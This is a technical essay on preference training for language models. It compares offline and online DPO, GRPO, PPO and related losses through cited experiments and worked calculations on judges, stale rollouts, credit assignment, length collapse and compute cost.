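Offline DPO may also do worse because it fails to keep the policy near the reference, but this probably explains only part of the gap. Song and colleagues added a KL term, which closed only some of it. SimPO, a contrastive loss with no reference policy, does well on several benchmarks, and the online and offline runs above used the same regulariser.

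Redundant samples might instead make the optimisation easier. The researchers tested this by adding prompts from the fine-tuning dataset to the online run, nearly tripling its data. The win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% on the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% on the larger. This is evidence that further samples stop helping, though the first batch could already have provided most of the benefit.

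Reward models might also make better use of varied data than policies do. To test this, the researchers built a narrower dataset, in which the fine-tuned 1.4-billion-parameter model wrote both summaries in each pair and GPT-4o chose between them. On this data, offline DPO reached 56.8%, online DPO from the fine-tuned model 58.8%, and online DPO from the offline DPO model 65.2%. Online training with the reward model still improved the offline DPO policy by 8.4 points, so the researchers reject this explanation as well.

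The same figures weaken the main result. Online DPO from the fine-tuned model led offline DPO by 6.4 points when other models had written the stored pairs, but by 2.0 when the model had written them itself. Much of the original lead may therefore come from the source of the responses rather than the separate judge. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4o both labelled the self-written pairs and judged the results, which probably helped offline DPO. The 8.4-point gain is better evidence for the judge, but it also involved a new batch of samples from a better policy. A cleaner test would keep those samples and use the policy's own implicit reward to label them.

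The last explanation is that reward models generalise better than policies, and the experiments support it. On held-out pairs, the smaller reward model assigned a likelihood of 0.593 to people's expressed preferences, compared with 0.526 for the DPO policy's implicit reward and 0.567 for a version of DPO without a reference policy. Likelihood partly measures the size of the margins, since tiny margins give a value near 0.5 even if every pair is in the right order. But the separate reward model was also the best at picking a good summary from up to 25 candidates. Swamy and colleagues accept that reward models generalise better and ask why, since the reward model and the policy started from the same checkpoint and learned from the same data.

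### Judging can be simpler than writing

On this view, a separate judge makes the difference because recognising a good response can be simpler than producing one. This is called the generation-verification gap. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a maze, where judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the goal without crossing a wall, while producing one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction.

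The argument for a separate judge assumes that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones. Without this assumption, the judge should make no difference if reward models and policies can express the same functions, because both searches cover the same set. If the true reward is simple, a reward model finds something close to it with limited data. RL then returns a policy that is optimal for this simple reward, so the whole procedure considers only policies that are optimal for some simple judge. Offline DPO has to use the same amount of data to choose among all policies.

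A policy is more complicated than a reward because it commits to early tokens before it has written the later ones. With β = 1 and a reference policy that gives every response of the same length the same probability, the optimal probability of a first token a is proportional to

Σ exp( r(y) ), summed over all responses y that begin with a.

Suppose the task is to write a two-digit number, with a reward of 5 for a multiple of 7 and 0 for anything else. Two multiples of 7 begin with 2 (21 and 28), but only 14 begins with 1. Summing exp(reward) over the ten numbers that begin with each digit gives about 305 for 2 and 157 for 1, so the optimal policy starts with 2 about 15% of the time and with 1 about 8% of the time. A judge only has to divide the finished number by 7, while the policy's choice of first digit also has to reflect how many multiples of 7 begin with each digit.

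DPO fits token probabilities, so it has to learn these sums from the preference pairs, whereas RL works them out from the reward by trial and error. Converting a policy into a reward is easy, but finding the policy for a given reward can be a hard planning problem. Swamy and colleagues therefore argue that rewriting the policy as a reward, as DPO does, doesn't make learning to generate any easier.

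They also looked for direct evidence that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. Larger policies, however, wrote better summaries.

The hypothesis predicts that the online advantage should vanish with unlimited data, because enough preferences would determine the policy directly. In the earlier version of the paper, the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points when the researchers varied the dataset's size. They took this to mean that the full dataset is still far too small. The experiment is consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't test its prediction. The later version reports a smaller gap of 6.4 points.

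### Removing the gap

A better test is to make judging and writing about equally hard, in which case the online advantage should disappear. Swamy and colleagues did this in two ways with the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

The first experiment used two-word summaries, which leave little to plan. GPT-4o wrote the pairs, chose the better summary in each, and judged the results. The win rate was 6.3% for the fine-tuned model, 21.9% after offline DPO and 23.2% after a further round of online DPO. The online round therefore added 1.3 points, compared with 9.6 for summaries of normal length.

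The second experiment made judging harder. The reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words of a summary appear, in the same order, in a reference summary written beforehand. Neither the policy nor the reward model could see the reference. A perfect judge would have to know the reference summary for every post, and anyone who knew it could copy it out. Offline DPO scored 0.354. A further round of online DPO scored 0.352, while a second epoch of offline DPO scored 0.358. The policy could therefore still improve with more offline training, but online training with the reward model did not improve it.

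Both results agree with the hypothesis and are the strongest evidence for it, because other explanations do not obviously predict them. But they may also have simpler explanations. A reward model that must infer unseen text is probably inaccurate, and any theory would predict little benefit from an inaccurate judge. Errors have less room to build up in a two-word summary than in a long response, and a modest number of stored pairs may already include most of the good summaries. Testing these explanations would require varying the difficulty of planning while keeping the response length and the judge's accuracy fixed.

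### When the judge and the policy have different limits

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi et al., 2025) studies the same question mathematically. It separates the effects of what the networks can express from the effects of limited data. With perfect data and optimisation, the outcome would depend on whether the reward model can represent the true reward and whether the policy network can represent the optimal policy.

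| Reward models include the true reward | Policies include the optimum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | RLHF does at least as well as DPO |
| No | Yes | DPO does at least as well as RLHF |
| No, with the same limits as the policies | No | RLHF and DPO can tie, and online DPO can beat both |

The earlier example of a policy that had to treat two prompts alike explains the second row. RLHF gave response A a probability of 0.73, and DPO gave it 0.61. With the true rewards, RLHF's choice is by definition the best this policy can do on the KL-penalised objective. DPO achieves only 72% of the possible improvement over the reference policy.

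If the limits are reversed, the policy can distinguish the prompts but the reward model cannot. The reward model then learns the same gap of 0.45 for both prompts, and RLHF gives A a probability of 0.61 on each. DPO learns the optimal probabilities, 0.95 and 0.27. RLHF does worse here because its separate reward model loses information that the policy could have used.

The last row matters most for the third view. If the networks have matching limits, a separately fitted judge gives RLHF no advantage over DPO, yet Shi and colleagues show that online DPO can still outperform both. This is probably because a limited model has to make errors somewhere, and training on the policy's current responses reduces errors on the responses it gives.

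With limited data, the judge can have an advantage even if both networks are flexible enough. Shi and colleagues construct a problem with a sparse reward, meaning that only a few of many features affect it, and prove that RLHF needs far fewer comparisons than DPO to recover a useful reward. A response of two tokens, y₁ and y₂, is enough to show how this can happen. Describe the first token by a list of d features, f(y₁), and let the reward be

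r(y₁, y₂) = β [ w · f(y₁) + g(y₁, y₂) ].

Here w is a list of d unknown weights, of which only k differ from zero, and g is a known score for how well the second token follows the first. A reward model only has to learn w. A policy has to choose y₁ first, and the formula for the optimum says that it should multiply the reference probability of y₁ by the exponential of

w · f(y₁) + log Σ π_ref(y₂ | y₁) exp( g(y₁, y₂) ), summed over y₂.

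The second term measures how good the possible continuations are. Suppose it equals v · f(y₁), where no weight in v is zero. The policy then needs the weights w + v, which generally have no zeros, so they are not sparse. With n comparisons, statistical theory gives a squared error of order k log d / n for a method that exploits sparsity and d / n for one that cannot. If d = 10,000 and k = 10, then k log d is about 92, so learning the policy directly takes roughly 100 times as many comparisons for the same error, leaving constants aside.

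This is a small example of the generation-verification gap, and the argument depends heavily on the details. Someone who fitted all d weights of the reward model without exploiting sparsity would lose the advantage. If a developer could calculate v, they could subtract it to give DPO the same advantage, but calculating v is the planning that RL would otherwise do.

### Why a DPO policy can be a poor judge

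Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute part of Swamy and colleagues' account. They compare a separately trained explicit reward model with a policy's implicit reward. Both start from the same model and train on the same pairs with the same loss. If judging with a policy required learning to generate, the implicit reward should do worst on tasks where generation is hard.

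There is a proof that a policy's implicit reward can rank responses perfectly even when the policy rarely produces a correct one. The implicit reward can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin of δ while the policy's chance of answering correctly rises by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference policy answers correctly once in a trillion attempts, the new policy can rank responses perfectly and still answer correctly only about once in 45 million attempts.

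They then trained Pythia-1B to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Finding one is believed to be much harder than checking one. On new networks, the explicit reward model ranked 98.0% of pairs correctly and the implicit one 99.3%, although the policy behind the implicit reward never generated a correct cycle.

This refutes the idea that an implicit reward is less accurate because it has to learn to generate, but not the argument about planning. In the example with multiples of 7, the first digit's probability has to change because good endings are common. If only one ending in a million were good, a reward of 5 would change the sum for a first digit by about 0.015%. The policy could leave the early tokens' probabilities almost unchanged and mostly adjust those of the last tokens, when the answer is nearly complete.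 It would then judge responses well but generate them badly, like the model in the experiment. Planning becomes a burden when a policy has to produce good responses often, which is the purpose of preference training.

Razin and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy of implicit rewards to their dependence on particular words. Suppose training changes only the last layer of the network. An explicit reward model scores a response by u · h, where h is the hidden state after the whole response and u is a single list of weights. An update on one pair then raises the score of any response whose hidden state resembles the preferred response's more than the rejected response's, whatever words it uses. A language model's last layer has a separate list of weights for each token. If "Yes" and "No" are the two responses in a pair, the update changes only the lists for those two tokens. "Sure" and "Nope",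 which never appear in the data, keep their old relative probability, so the implicit reward scores them equally however long training lasts.

With longer responses, an implicit reward model can do worse than if it had learned nothing. The researchers trained four small models to prefer agreement with a statement to disagreement, using four handwritten responses of each kind. Both the explicit and the implicit reward models ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, because they almost always ranked the reworded disagreement higher. This resembles the catastrophic kind of likelihood displacement.

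Results on real preference data were less extreme. Razin and colleagues trained both types from six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset. They then tested them on new, paraphrased and translated responses, where the explicit models were usually more accurate. On mathematics and code, which were new subjects, the implicit models did as well or better. An explicit judge is therefore better at recognising familiar content in new words, but not at every kind of generalisation.

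That strength helps in online training because a policy's new responses often repeat familiar content in different words. The explicit judge labels these responses, and DPO's loss then trains the policy on the tokens it had failed to generalise to.

### Whether a separate judge makes the difference fundamental

These results support a real distinction between fitting a policy directly to preferences and fitting a judge first. The two methods can share an optimum and still generalise differently from the same limited data. If a developer ran PPO on a DPO policy using that policy's own implicit reward, with the same reference and the same β, PPO would have nothing to improve, because the policy is already optimal for that reward. The gain therefore has to come from a judge that ranks some responses differently from the policy's implicit reward and is more often correct.

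But this distinction does not separate RL from contrastive training. All of Swamy and colleagues' online runs used DPO's loss, so they combined contrastive training with a separate judge. A developer can add such a judge to offline DPO without changing the loss. A DPO policy can even serve as part of the judge. When Swamy and colleagues used a DPO policy's implicit reward to choose among that policy's own summaries, the win rate improved, though it improved more when they used the separate reward model.

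PPO and GRPO need some kind of judge to score new rollouts, while DPO can run on stored preferences alone. The judge is therefore part of the usual definition of RL but optional for DPO. This difference gives no reason to expect different results once both methods have the same judge.

A separate judge is also not sufficient. When Tang and colleagues shuffled the pairs but kept the judge's labels, most of the online advantage disappeared on three of four datasets.

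### When the judge is a rule

Most of the argument changes if a rule can check the answers. The judge does not have to be learned, so it no longer matters whether a reward takes fewer examples to learn than a policy. Unfamiliar wording also does not cause errors in a rule the way it does in an implicit reward. The planning problem remains, because the policy still has to learn how to begin a proof even when a rule can check the finished one.

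When a rule judges the answers, the argument that fresh samples add no information no longer applies either, because each check of a new answer adds evidence. Offline training on a fixed set of answers cannot make up for the missing evidence by generalising better.

In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, the same rule judged responses for both offline and online DPO, and online DPO still did better. When the judge is a rule, the advantage depends on applying it to new responses, which DPO and GRPO can do equally well.

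Even a perfect rule can approve a correct answer only if the model generates one. The model that learned to recognise Hamiltonian cycles never generated one. If a developer had trained it further with a rule that checks cycles, neither GRPO nor online DPO would have had a correct cycle to learn from.

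## Differences that remain when both methods use fresh samples

Online DPO and GRPO can use the same judge and the same recent rollouts. Their first updates on one good and one bad rollout then have the same direction, so any remaining differences come from later updates, older responses, graded scores and long outputs. Some of these differences distinguish RL algorithms from each other, or versions of DPO from each other, more than they distinguish RL from contrastive training.

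### Training on older responses

Even training described as online often uses slightly old rollouts, because generation and training run at different speeds. DPO seems better suited to this because its loss compares the policy with the reference on a pair of responses, and the formula works regardless of where the responses came from. GRPO needs responses from the current policy or a correction for their age, which its clipped probability ratios provide. Lanchantin and colleagues kept GRPO strictly on-policy because this correction lacks a proof. They also note that no theorem guarantees that a lower DPO loss means a higher average reward.

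Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, argue that GRPO's basic update does not depend on the source of the responses either. They study a simplified GRPO with no clipping, no probability ratios and no division by the standard deviation. Their derivation starts from the KL-penalised objective, with the current policy π_t as the reference. At its optimum, any two responses to a prompt satisfy

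r(y₁) − β log [ π(y₁)/π_t(y₁) ] = r(y₂) − β log [ π(y₂)/π_t(y₂) ].

Yao and colleagues square the difference between the two sides and add up the squares over all pairs in a group. They then take a single gradient step from π = π_t, where both logarithms are zero. Each pair contributes (r_i − r_j) · [ g(y_i) − g(y_j) ], up to a constant, and the sum over all pairs is proportional to

Σ_i (r_i − r̄) · g(y_i),

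where r̄ is the group's average reward. This is the simplified GRPO update, and the derivation never assumes that the responses came from the current policy.

The argument justifies a single update, but not many updates on the same stored data. In Yao and colleagues' own counterexample, three responses have rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and make up 30%, 60% and 10% of the stored data. The average reward is 0.58, so the responses' advantages (reward minus average), weighted by frequency, are −0.174, +0.132 and +0.042. Repeating this update leads to a policy that always gives the second-best response. With fresh samples, the average reward would rise as the policy improved, and once it passed 0.8, the second-best response would have a negative advantage.

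Offline DPO would do better on this data if the rewards determined the labels and each response had its own adjustable score. At first it would also raise the second response the most, because that response wins many comparisons with the first. But the weight on those pairs would shrink as their margin grew, and the weight on pairs the policy misorders would increase, so the best response would eventually overtake the second.

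GRPO's counterpart to this shrinking weight is clipping. Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics, varying how old the rollouts were. In their most extreme test, every rollout came from the starting model, so the policy gradient was trained on stored responses. The comparisons of DPO with GRPO lacked a run of this kind.

Without clipping, training collapsed. With clipping, the results were nearly identical with and without the probability ratios. This may be because a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 changes a token's effect on the update by at most 20%. Widening the clipping range to between 0.4 and 3 made learning faster without making it unstable, except when all the data came from the starting model, where faster learning meant less stability. The experiment did not include DPO, so it shows that a policy gradient needs some limit on updates from old data,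 but not whether clipping limits them as well as DPO does.

Mroueh, Dupuis and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization*, tested GRPO on responses from a copy of the model that was refreshed only every ten updates. They sampled a new batch from this copy for each update and used it once. With a half-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, this version reached 50% accuracy, while ordinary GRPO was unstable and peaked at 45%. Reusing each batch for ten updates made learning slower over one pass through the data. With a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, fresh and older responses worked about equally well, and both raised the best MATH-500 score from 83% to 87%.

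Old responses probably did not cause the improvement on the smaller model, because ordinary GRPO also reached 50% when the researchers skipped prompts on which all 16 rollouts earned the same reward. On such prompts every advantage is zero, but the KL term still pulls the policy towards the reference. It is safer to conclude that a delay of ten updates did no harm.

Mroueh and colleagues also offer a theorem to show that GRPO improves the policy when the responses are not too old. Let α be the policy that wrote the responses, π_k the current policy and π the updated one. V is a policy's average reward on a prompt, and s is the standard deviation of the rewards under α. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two policies' probabilities. For rewards between 0 and 1, the theorem is that

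V(π) − V(π_k) ≥ [ V(π) − V(α) ]/s − 2 · [ (1 − s)/s ] · TV(π, α) − 2 · TV(π_k, α).

The last term grows as the responses get older. But the bound as stated cannot guarantee an improvement. V(π) − V(α) is at most TV(π, α), and s is at most ½, so the right-hand side is never above zero (apart from a small constant that the paper adds to s). The constants in the proof are twice as large as necessary, and without the two factors of 2 the bound can be positive.

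DPO can also become unstable when the responses it trains on are too old. Lanchantin and colleagues could refresh the generator only every 100 updates in mathematics, but found that interval too unstable for instruction following, where 32 updates covered the whole set of prompts. The intervals in these studies are hard to compare, because 100 small updates can change a policy less than ten large ones.

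### Scores and rankings

A preference pair records only the order of two scores, while GRPO with three or more rollouts also uses the sizes of the gaps between scores. The table compares two groups of three responses. The DPO column shows each response's total weight in the first update, in units of β/2, if the developer trains on all three possible pairs.

| Scores | GRPO advantages | DPO weights |
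|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | +0.84, +0.56, −1.40 | +2, 0, −2 |
| 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 | +1.40, −0.56, −0.84 | +2, 0, −2 |

Of three responses, GRPO makes the middle one more probable when it is nearly as good as the best, and less probable when it is nearly as bad as the worst. DPO treats both cases the same, because the middle response wins one comparison and loses one, which gives it a weight of zero. If the developer pairs only the best response with the worst, DPO does not use the middle one.

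Whether the extra information helps depends on how reliable the gaps between scores are. In Lanchantin and colleagues' instruction-following runs, GRPO used the reward model's raw scores and DPO used only the best and worst responses, yet online DPO did better in three of the four comparisons. A reward model trained on comparisons may rank responses well even if the gaps between its scores are unreliable.

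A developer can also keep the sizes in a pairwise loss. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, train the policy to predict the difference between two rewards:

L_REBEL = E[ ( m − [ r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ] )² ]

Here m is the usual margin between y and y′, with the current policy as the reference. Each round has four steps.

1. Sample y from the current policy, and take y′ either from the current policy or from a stored dataset.
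2. Score both responses.
3. Update the policy to reduce the loss.
4. Make the new policy the reference for the next round.

REBEL is close to IPO, the contrastive loss with a squared error. IPO's loss is lowest when every pair has a margin of ½, and REBEL's is lowest when each pair's margin equals its reward gap. Suppose the three responses with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 are the only possible ones and start out equally probable, with β = 0.5. REBEL's target margins are then 0.1 between the first two and 0.7 between the last two, which gives probabilities of 49%, 41% and 10%. These are also the optimal probabilities for KL-penalised RL. DPO with labels from the same scores would keep pushing the best response towards 100%, because it wins every comparison.

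REBEL is hard to classify as either RL or contrastive training. Its loss compares pairs, like DPO's, and needs no value network or clipping. But Yao and colleagues derive the simplified GRPO update from this same loss, so a single gradient step on it is a policy gradient. Gao and colleagues prove that natural policy gradient, an older RL algorithm that limits changes in the policy's probabilities rather than in its parameters, approximately solves REBEL's regression problem.

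"REBEL: Reinforcement Learning via Regressing Relative Rewards" reports that REBEL did better than PPO and DPO at summarisation with models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. The DPO runs were offline, so the comparison with DPO does not separate the effect of graded rewards from the effect of fresh samples.

According to Yao and colleagues, contrastive policy gradient (CoPG) starts from the same squared loss on pairs. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses CoPG to train a model on an LLM judge's numerical ratings, because CoPG accepts any reward and does not require preferences. Contrastive training can therefore use either graded scores or just their order.

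### Credit within long responses

A response of thousands of tokens can fail because of one bad step, but GRPO gives every token in it the same negative advantage, and DPO gives every token the same weight, −βσ(−m). PPO differs from both because its value network lets it give different steps different advantages. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps on a task, and the network predicts a 60% chance of success before step 12 and a 5% chance after it. In the simplest version of PPO, the advantage of step 12 is the change in the prediction, −0.55, and a step that leaves the prediction unchanged gets an advantage of zero.

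Precise credit could matter a lot in long tasks. Zhao and colleagues describe the text so far as a state and the next token as an action, so one early choice can change every later state. Giving all tokens equal credit is still correct on average, because a step that has no effect on the outcome occurs in both successes and failures, and its updates cancel over many fresh rollouts. But equal credit adds noise, which grows with the number of irrelevant steps. A value network can reduce this noise, but an inaccurate one can also move the policy in the wrong direction.

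Groups of rollouts provide some credit for individual steps without a value network. Suppose that two of eight attempts at a task succeed. Three attempts, including both successes, begin with the same search, and the other five begin with the same guess. GRPO's usual advantages are +1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure, so the total weight is 2 × 1.73 − 0.58, or about +2.9, on the search and 5 × −0.58, or about −2.9, on the guess. GRPO therefore favours the search even though it never scores either step on its own.

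DPO does the same if the developer trains on all 12 pairs of a success and a failure. When both responses in a pair begin with the search, their effects on the probability of those tokens cancel, but when only the successful one does, the search becomes more probable. At the first update, if neither method divides by length, both give the opening steps credit in the same proportions. This helps most when attempts share whole actions, as agents' attempts may, whereas two long pieces of free text rarely share more than their opening words.

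There is little evidence on how much finer credit assignment helps. In Yue and colleagues' study of what RL can teach a model to solve, PPO and GRPO gave similar results. PPO beat iterative DPO in Xu and colleagues' dialogue experiments, but it also trained on fresher responses. Yao and colleagues extend their derivation to agents by treating a whole sequence of steps as one response with one reward, and leave rewards for single steps to future work. None of these studies varied only the credit scheme.

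Length also affects DPO and GRPO differently, because DPO's margin adds up changes over the whole response, while GRPO's clipping applies to each token separately. In the earlier example with β = 0.1 and responses of 100 tokens, a change of 0.1 in each token's log-probability cut DPO's weight on the pair to less than a quarter. With responses of 10,000 tokens, a change of 0.001 has the same effect, yet it gives a GRPO ratio of only about 1.001, far below the clipping limit. With a frozen reference, the same β therefore constrains each token much more tightly in a long response than in a short one. A developer can compensate by lowering β or refreshing the reference.

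### Length collapse, entropy and the optimiser

In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, updating the reference model affected the stability of online DPO. With a frozen reference, it was prone to length collapse, in which responses became extremely short and accuracy fell, and faster training increased the risk. When the researchers updated the reference together with the generator, responses gradually became longer. They suspect the collapse occurred largely because the starting model's responses were mostly either very short or very long, and the short ones were more often correct.

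This does not explain why a frozen reference makes matters worse, when it ought to be safer. One possible reason lies in the formula for the margin. Responses sampled from the current policy are, on average, more probable under that policy than under an old reference, and the difference in log-probability adds up over the tokens. Suppose it averages 0.01 per token, β is 0.1, and one response in a pair is 1,000 tokens longer than the other. The margin is then about 1 if the long response is correct and about −1 if the short one is, which makes the factor σ(−m) about 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second.

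Pairs that favour brevity then get 2.7 times as much weight as pairs that favour length. Refreshing the reference at every update sets all the margins to zero and removes this bias.

The instruction-following runs are consistent with this explanation. They also had a frozen reference, but β was 0.01, so the same drift would change the relative weight by only about 10%. Responses in those runs still grew longer, but the reward model's bias towards long responses may be enough to explain that. GRPO's advantages do not depend on the reference, so drift from it cannot bias them.

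Dividing by length can bias GRPO instead. Lanchantin and colleagues removed the division from GRPO's loss after finding that it made training less stable. They point out that dividing by length weakens the gradients of long responses, which could favour short ones. It also weakens the penalty on long wrong answers, which has the opposite effect. They saw a similar trend when they added a length-normalised imitation term to DPO, so the problem is not specific to RL.

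Entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens, collapsed under both methods. A policy with very low entropy gives nearly the same response every time. In mathematics, entropy fell sharply under GRPO, online DPO and semi-online DPO. It appeared stable under offline DPO, but the researchers measured it on the training rollouts, which came from the starting model. Adding a term that rewards high entropy did not reliably fix the problem in semi-online DPO. The decline was milder in instruction following, perhaps because scores there are graded and improve gradually.

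Likelihood displacement, by contrast, was not much of a problem. The log-probabilities of the preferred responses did not fall substantially in the online and semi-online mathematics runs. Adding a loss term to keep them high did not help, although it had in earlier work on iterative DPO.

Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO training diverge suddenly, and found that this was less common with a larger ε, a small constant in the Adam optimiser. They suggest that a tiny ε keeps the steps large even when the gradients are close to zero and mostly noise. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by the recent size of its gradients plus ε. If that size is 10⁻⁶, the step is about 99% of the learning rate when ε is 10⁻⁸, but about 1% when ε is 10⁻⁴.

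When DPO's weights on all pairs shrink together, Adam with a small ε cancels much of the reduction by scaling the steps back up. With a large ε, the steps shrink too. How much DPO slows down as it learns therefore depends on the optimiser as well as the loss.

### A contrastive loss on GRPO's rollouts

The most direct way to test the form of the loss is to keep GRPO's fresh groups and correctness rule but replace its loss with a contrastive one. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) does this with contrastive sequence-level policy optimisation (ConSPO). The paper first rewrites GRPO as a comparison, as Wu and colleagues did. In this form, GRPO increases the gap between the average scores of correct and incorrect rollouts, where a rollout's score is the average of its clipped probability ratios.

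The researchers criticize this because a probability ratio measures change since the last batch, so the gap between the ratios for correct and incorrect responses can grow while an incorrect response remains more probable than a correct one. They also object that GRPO gives all the correct rollouts in a group the same weight, even if the policy already strongly prefers some of them to the incorrect ones.

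ConSPO instead scores a rollout by its average log-probability per token, s(y) = log π(y | x) / T. It then compares each correct rollout y_i with all the incorrect rollouts in the group:

P_i = exp(s(y_i)/τ) / { exp(s(y_i)/τ) + Σ_j exp(s(y_j)/τ) }

The sum Σ_j runs over the incorrect rollouts, and τ is a temperature that controls how much differences in score matter. Training maximises the average of τ log P_i over the correct rollouts. The weight on a correct rollout is proportional to 1 − P_i, so it shrinks as the rollout's score rises relative to those of the incorrect ones. Training pushes down incorrect rollouts more strongly when their scores are higher. The full method also subtracts a small margin, which rises from zero early in training, from each correct rollout's score.

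With one correct and one incorrect rollout, P_i is σ( [s(y⁺) − s(y⁻)]/τ ). The loss is then the same as DPO's, except that it includes the small margin, has no reference policy, uses average log-probabilities instead of totals, and has 1/τ in place of β.

The table gives average scores on seven mathematics tests, or four for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

| Starting model | Before training | GRPO | Best other method tested | ConSPO |
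|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.0 | 42.8 | 44.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.7 | 55.1 | 55.4 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.8 | 49.1 | 49.9 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 18.4 | 30.3 | 31.9 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.9 | 27.4 | 28.6 | 29.2 |

ConSPO beat GRPO by 1.8 to 4.4 points and the best alternative by 0.6 to 2.1. The researchers tested each model every 100 steps and reported each method's best result, which somewhat inflates all the scores.

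The gains probably have less to do with the changing weights than the paper suggests. The researchers set τ to 10, but average log-probabilities per token usually differ by only a few tenths within a group. A difference of 0.2 between two incorrect rollouts changes their relative weight by only about 2% (exp(0.02) ≈ 1.02). So in practice, ConSPO also gives nearly the same weight to all the incorrect rollouts in a group, and does the same for the correct ones.

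ConSPO weights prompts differently from GRPO. With nearly equal scores, the total weight on the correct rollouts is about N/(N + 1), where N is the number of incorrect ones. In a group of eight, that is 0.88 if one rollout is correct and 0.80 if four are. GRPO's corresponding weights are 0.33 and 0.50, so ConSPO emphasizes hard prompts more than GRPO does. In large groups, ConSPO's first update roughly follows the gradient of the log-odds of a correct answer, as DPO's does with pairs from a large pool.

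The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time, using the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Replacing the contrastive objective with GRPO's difference of averages lowered the result from 44.4 to 42.7. That change also restores GRPO's weighting of prompts, so the drop cannot be attributed to the objective or the weighting alone. Going back to clipped ratios as scores lowered the result from 44.4 to 43.4, although both kinds of score have the same gradient at the first update on a batch.

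Removing the margin lowered the result to 44.1, and keeping it constant lowered it to 43.9. But the margin was at most 0.01, which at a temperature of 10 changes the weights by less than 0.1%, so differences of about half a point seem to be noise.

ConSPO's lead over GRPO is larger than that, so the form of the loss can matter even when the kind of fresh rollouts and the rule are the same. But versions of GRPO differ from each other by as much. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by the standard deviation, averaged 39.0, and SAPO, which replaces hard clipping with a gradual limit, averaged 42.8. The gap between these two RL algorithms is more than twice ConSPO's lead over SAPO.

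## What the equivalences settle about choosing a method

A developer who already samples fresh responses and has a judge for them can choose between GRPO and online DPO largely on convenience. When the theorems' conditions hold, the two losses have the same optimal policy, and on a pair of one good and one bad rollout, their initial gradients point in the same direction. The experiments roughly agree, since neither loss was consistently better on fresh responses.

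The proofs do not justify replacing fresh samples with a fixed dataset. The gradient result concerns a pair of responses the developer already has, and the result about optima compares two methods trained on the same preferences. A developer who switches from GRPO to offline DPO on stored responses from the starting model changes the data as well as the loss. In Lanchantin and colleagues' training runs on mathematics, the old data caused the worse results.

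Hyperparameter settings do not carry over either. Lanchantin and colleagues set DPO's β to 0.01 for chat, while *WildTrace* (2026) set it to 5 when retraining a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. Anyone who swaps the loss still has to search for a suitable learning rate and β.

### What each method costs

| Method | Models used in training | Responses generated during training | Judgements needed |
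|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Policy, reference | None | A preference for each stored pair |
| Online DPO with a reward model | Policy, reference, reward model | At least two per prompt | Comparisons to train the reward model |
| GRPO with a reward model and a KL term | Policy, reference, reward model | A group per prompt | Comparisons to train the reward model |
| PPO with a reward model | Policy, reference, reward model, value network | At least one per prompt | Comparisons to train the reward model |
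| GRPO with a rule and no KL term | Policy | A group per prompt | An answer or a set of tests for each prompt |

Online methods usually need extra copies of the policy on the machines that generate responses. Offline DPO needs only one model in memory if the developer computes the reference model's probabilities beforehand.

Even offline DPO takes more compute than supervised fine-tuning. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) estimates 33 hours for three passes of DPO on one H100 GPU, against 11 hours for fine-tuning. One would expect a factor of about three, since DPO runs two responses through two models. The paper's GRPO runs used four GPUs.

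Generating responses is the slowest part of online training. With 10,000 prompts and responses of 2,000 tokens, one pass generates 40 million tokens at two rollouts per prompt and 320 million at 16. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a speed of about 2,900 tokens per second on a machine with eight A100 GPUs, at which the two passes would take about 4 and 30 hours. At the 881 tokens per second of the developers' previous software, they would take about 13 and 101 hours.

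The loss does not determine the number of rollouts. If online DPO picks its pair from 16 responses, it generates as many tokens as GRPO with groups of 16, but updates the policy on only 40 million of them. Reusing responses reduces the amount of generation. Offline DPO can train on the same 40 million tokens ten times, whereas ten passes with two fresh rollouts per prompt require generating 400 million.

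Whether 16 rollouts are worth the money depends partly on how many prompts the developer has. With a rule that gives 0 or 1, a prompt is useful only if its rollouts include both a success and a failure. The table applies this to the 10,000 prompts.

| Pass rate | Useful prompts, 2 rollouts | Useful prompts, 16 rollouts | Tokens per useful prompt, 2 rollouts | Tokens per useful prompt, 16 rollouts |
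|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 | 32,000 |
| 10% | 1,800 | 8,150 | 22,000 | 39,000 |
| 1% | 198 | 1,485 | 202,000 | 215,000 |

Pairs require less sampling per useful prompt in every row, but on hard prompts the difference nearly disappears, and a group of 16 gives a better estimate of the update. Pairs therefore suit a developer with plenty of moderately difficult prompts, while larger groups make more sense when good prompts are scarce.

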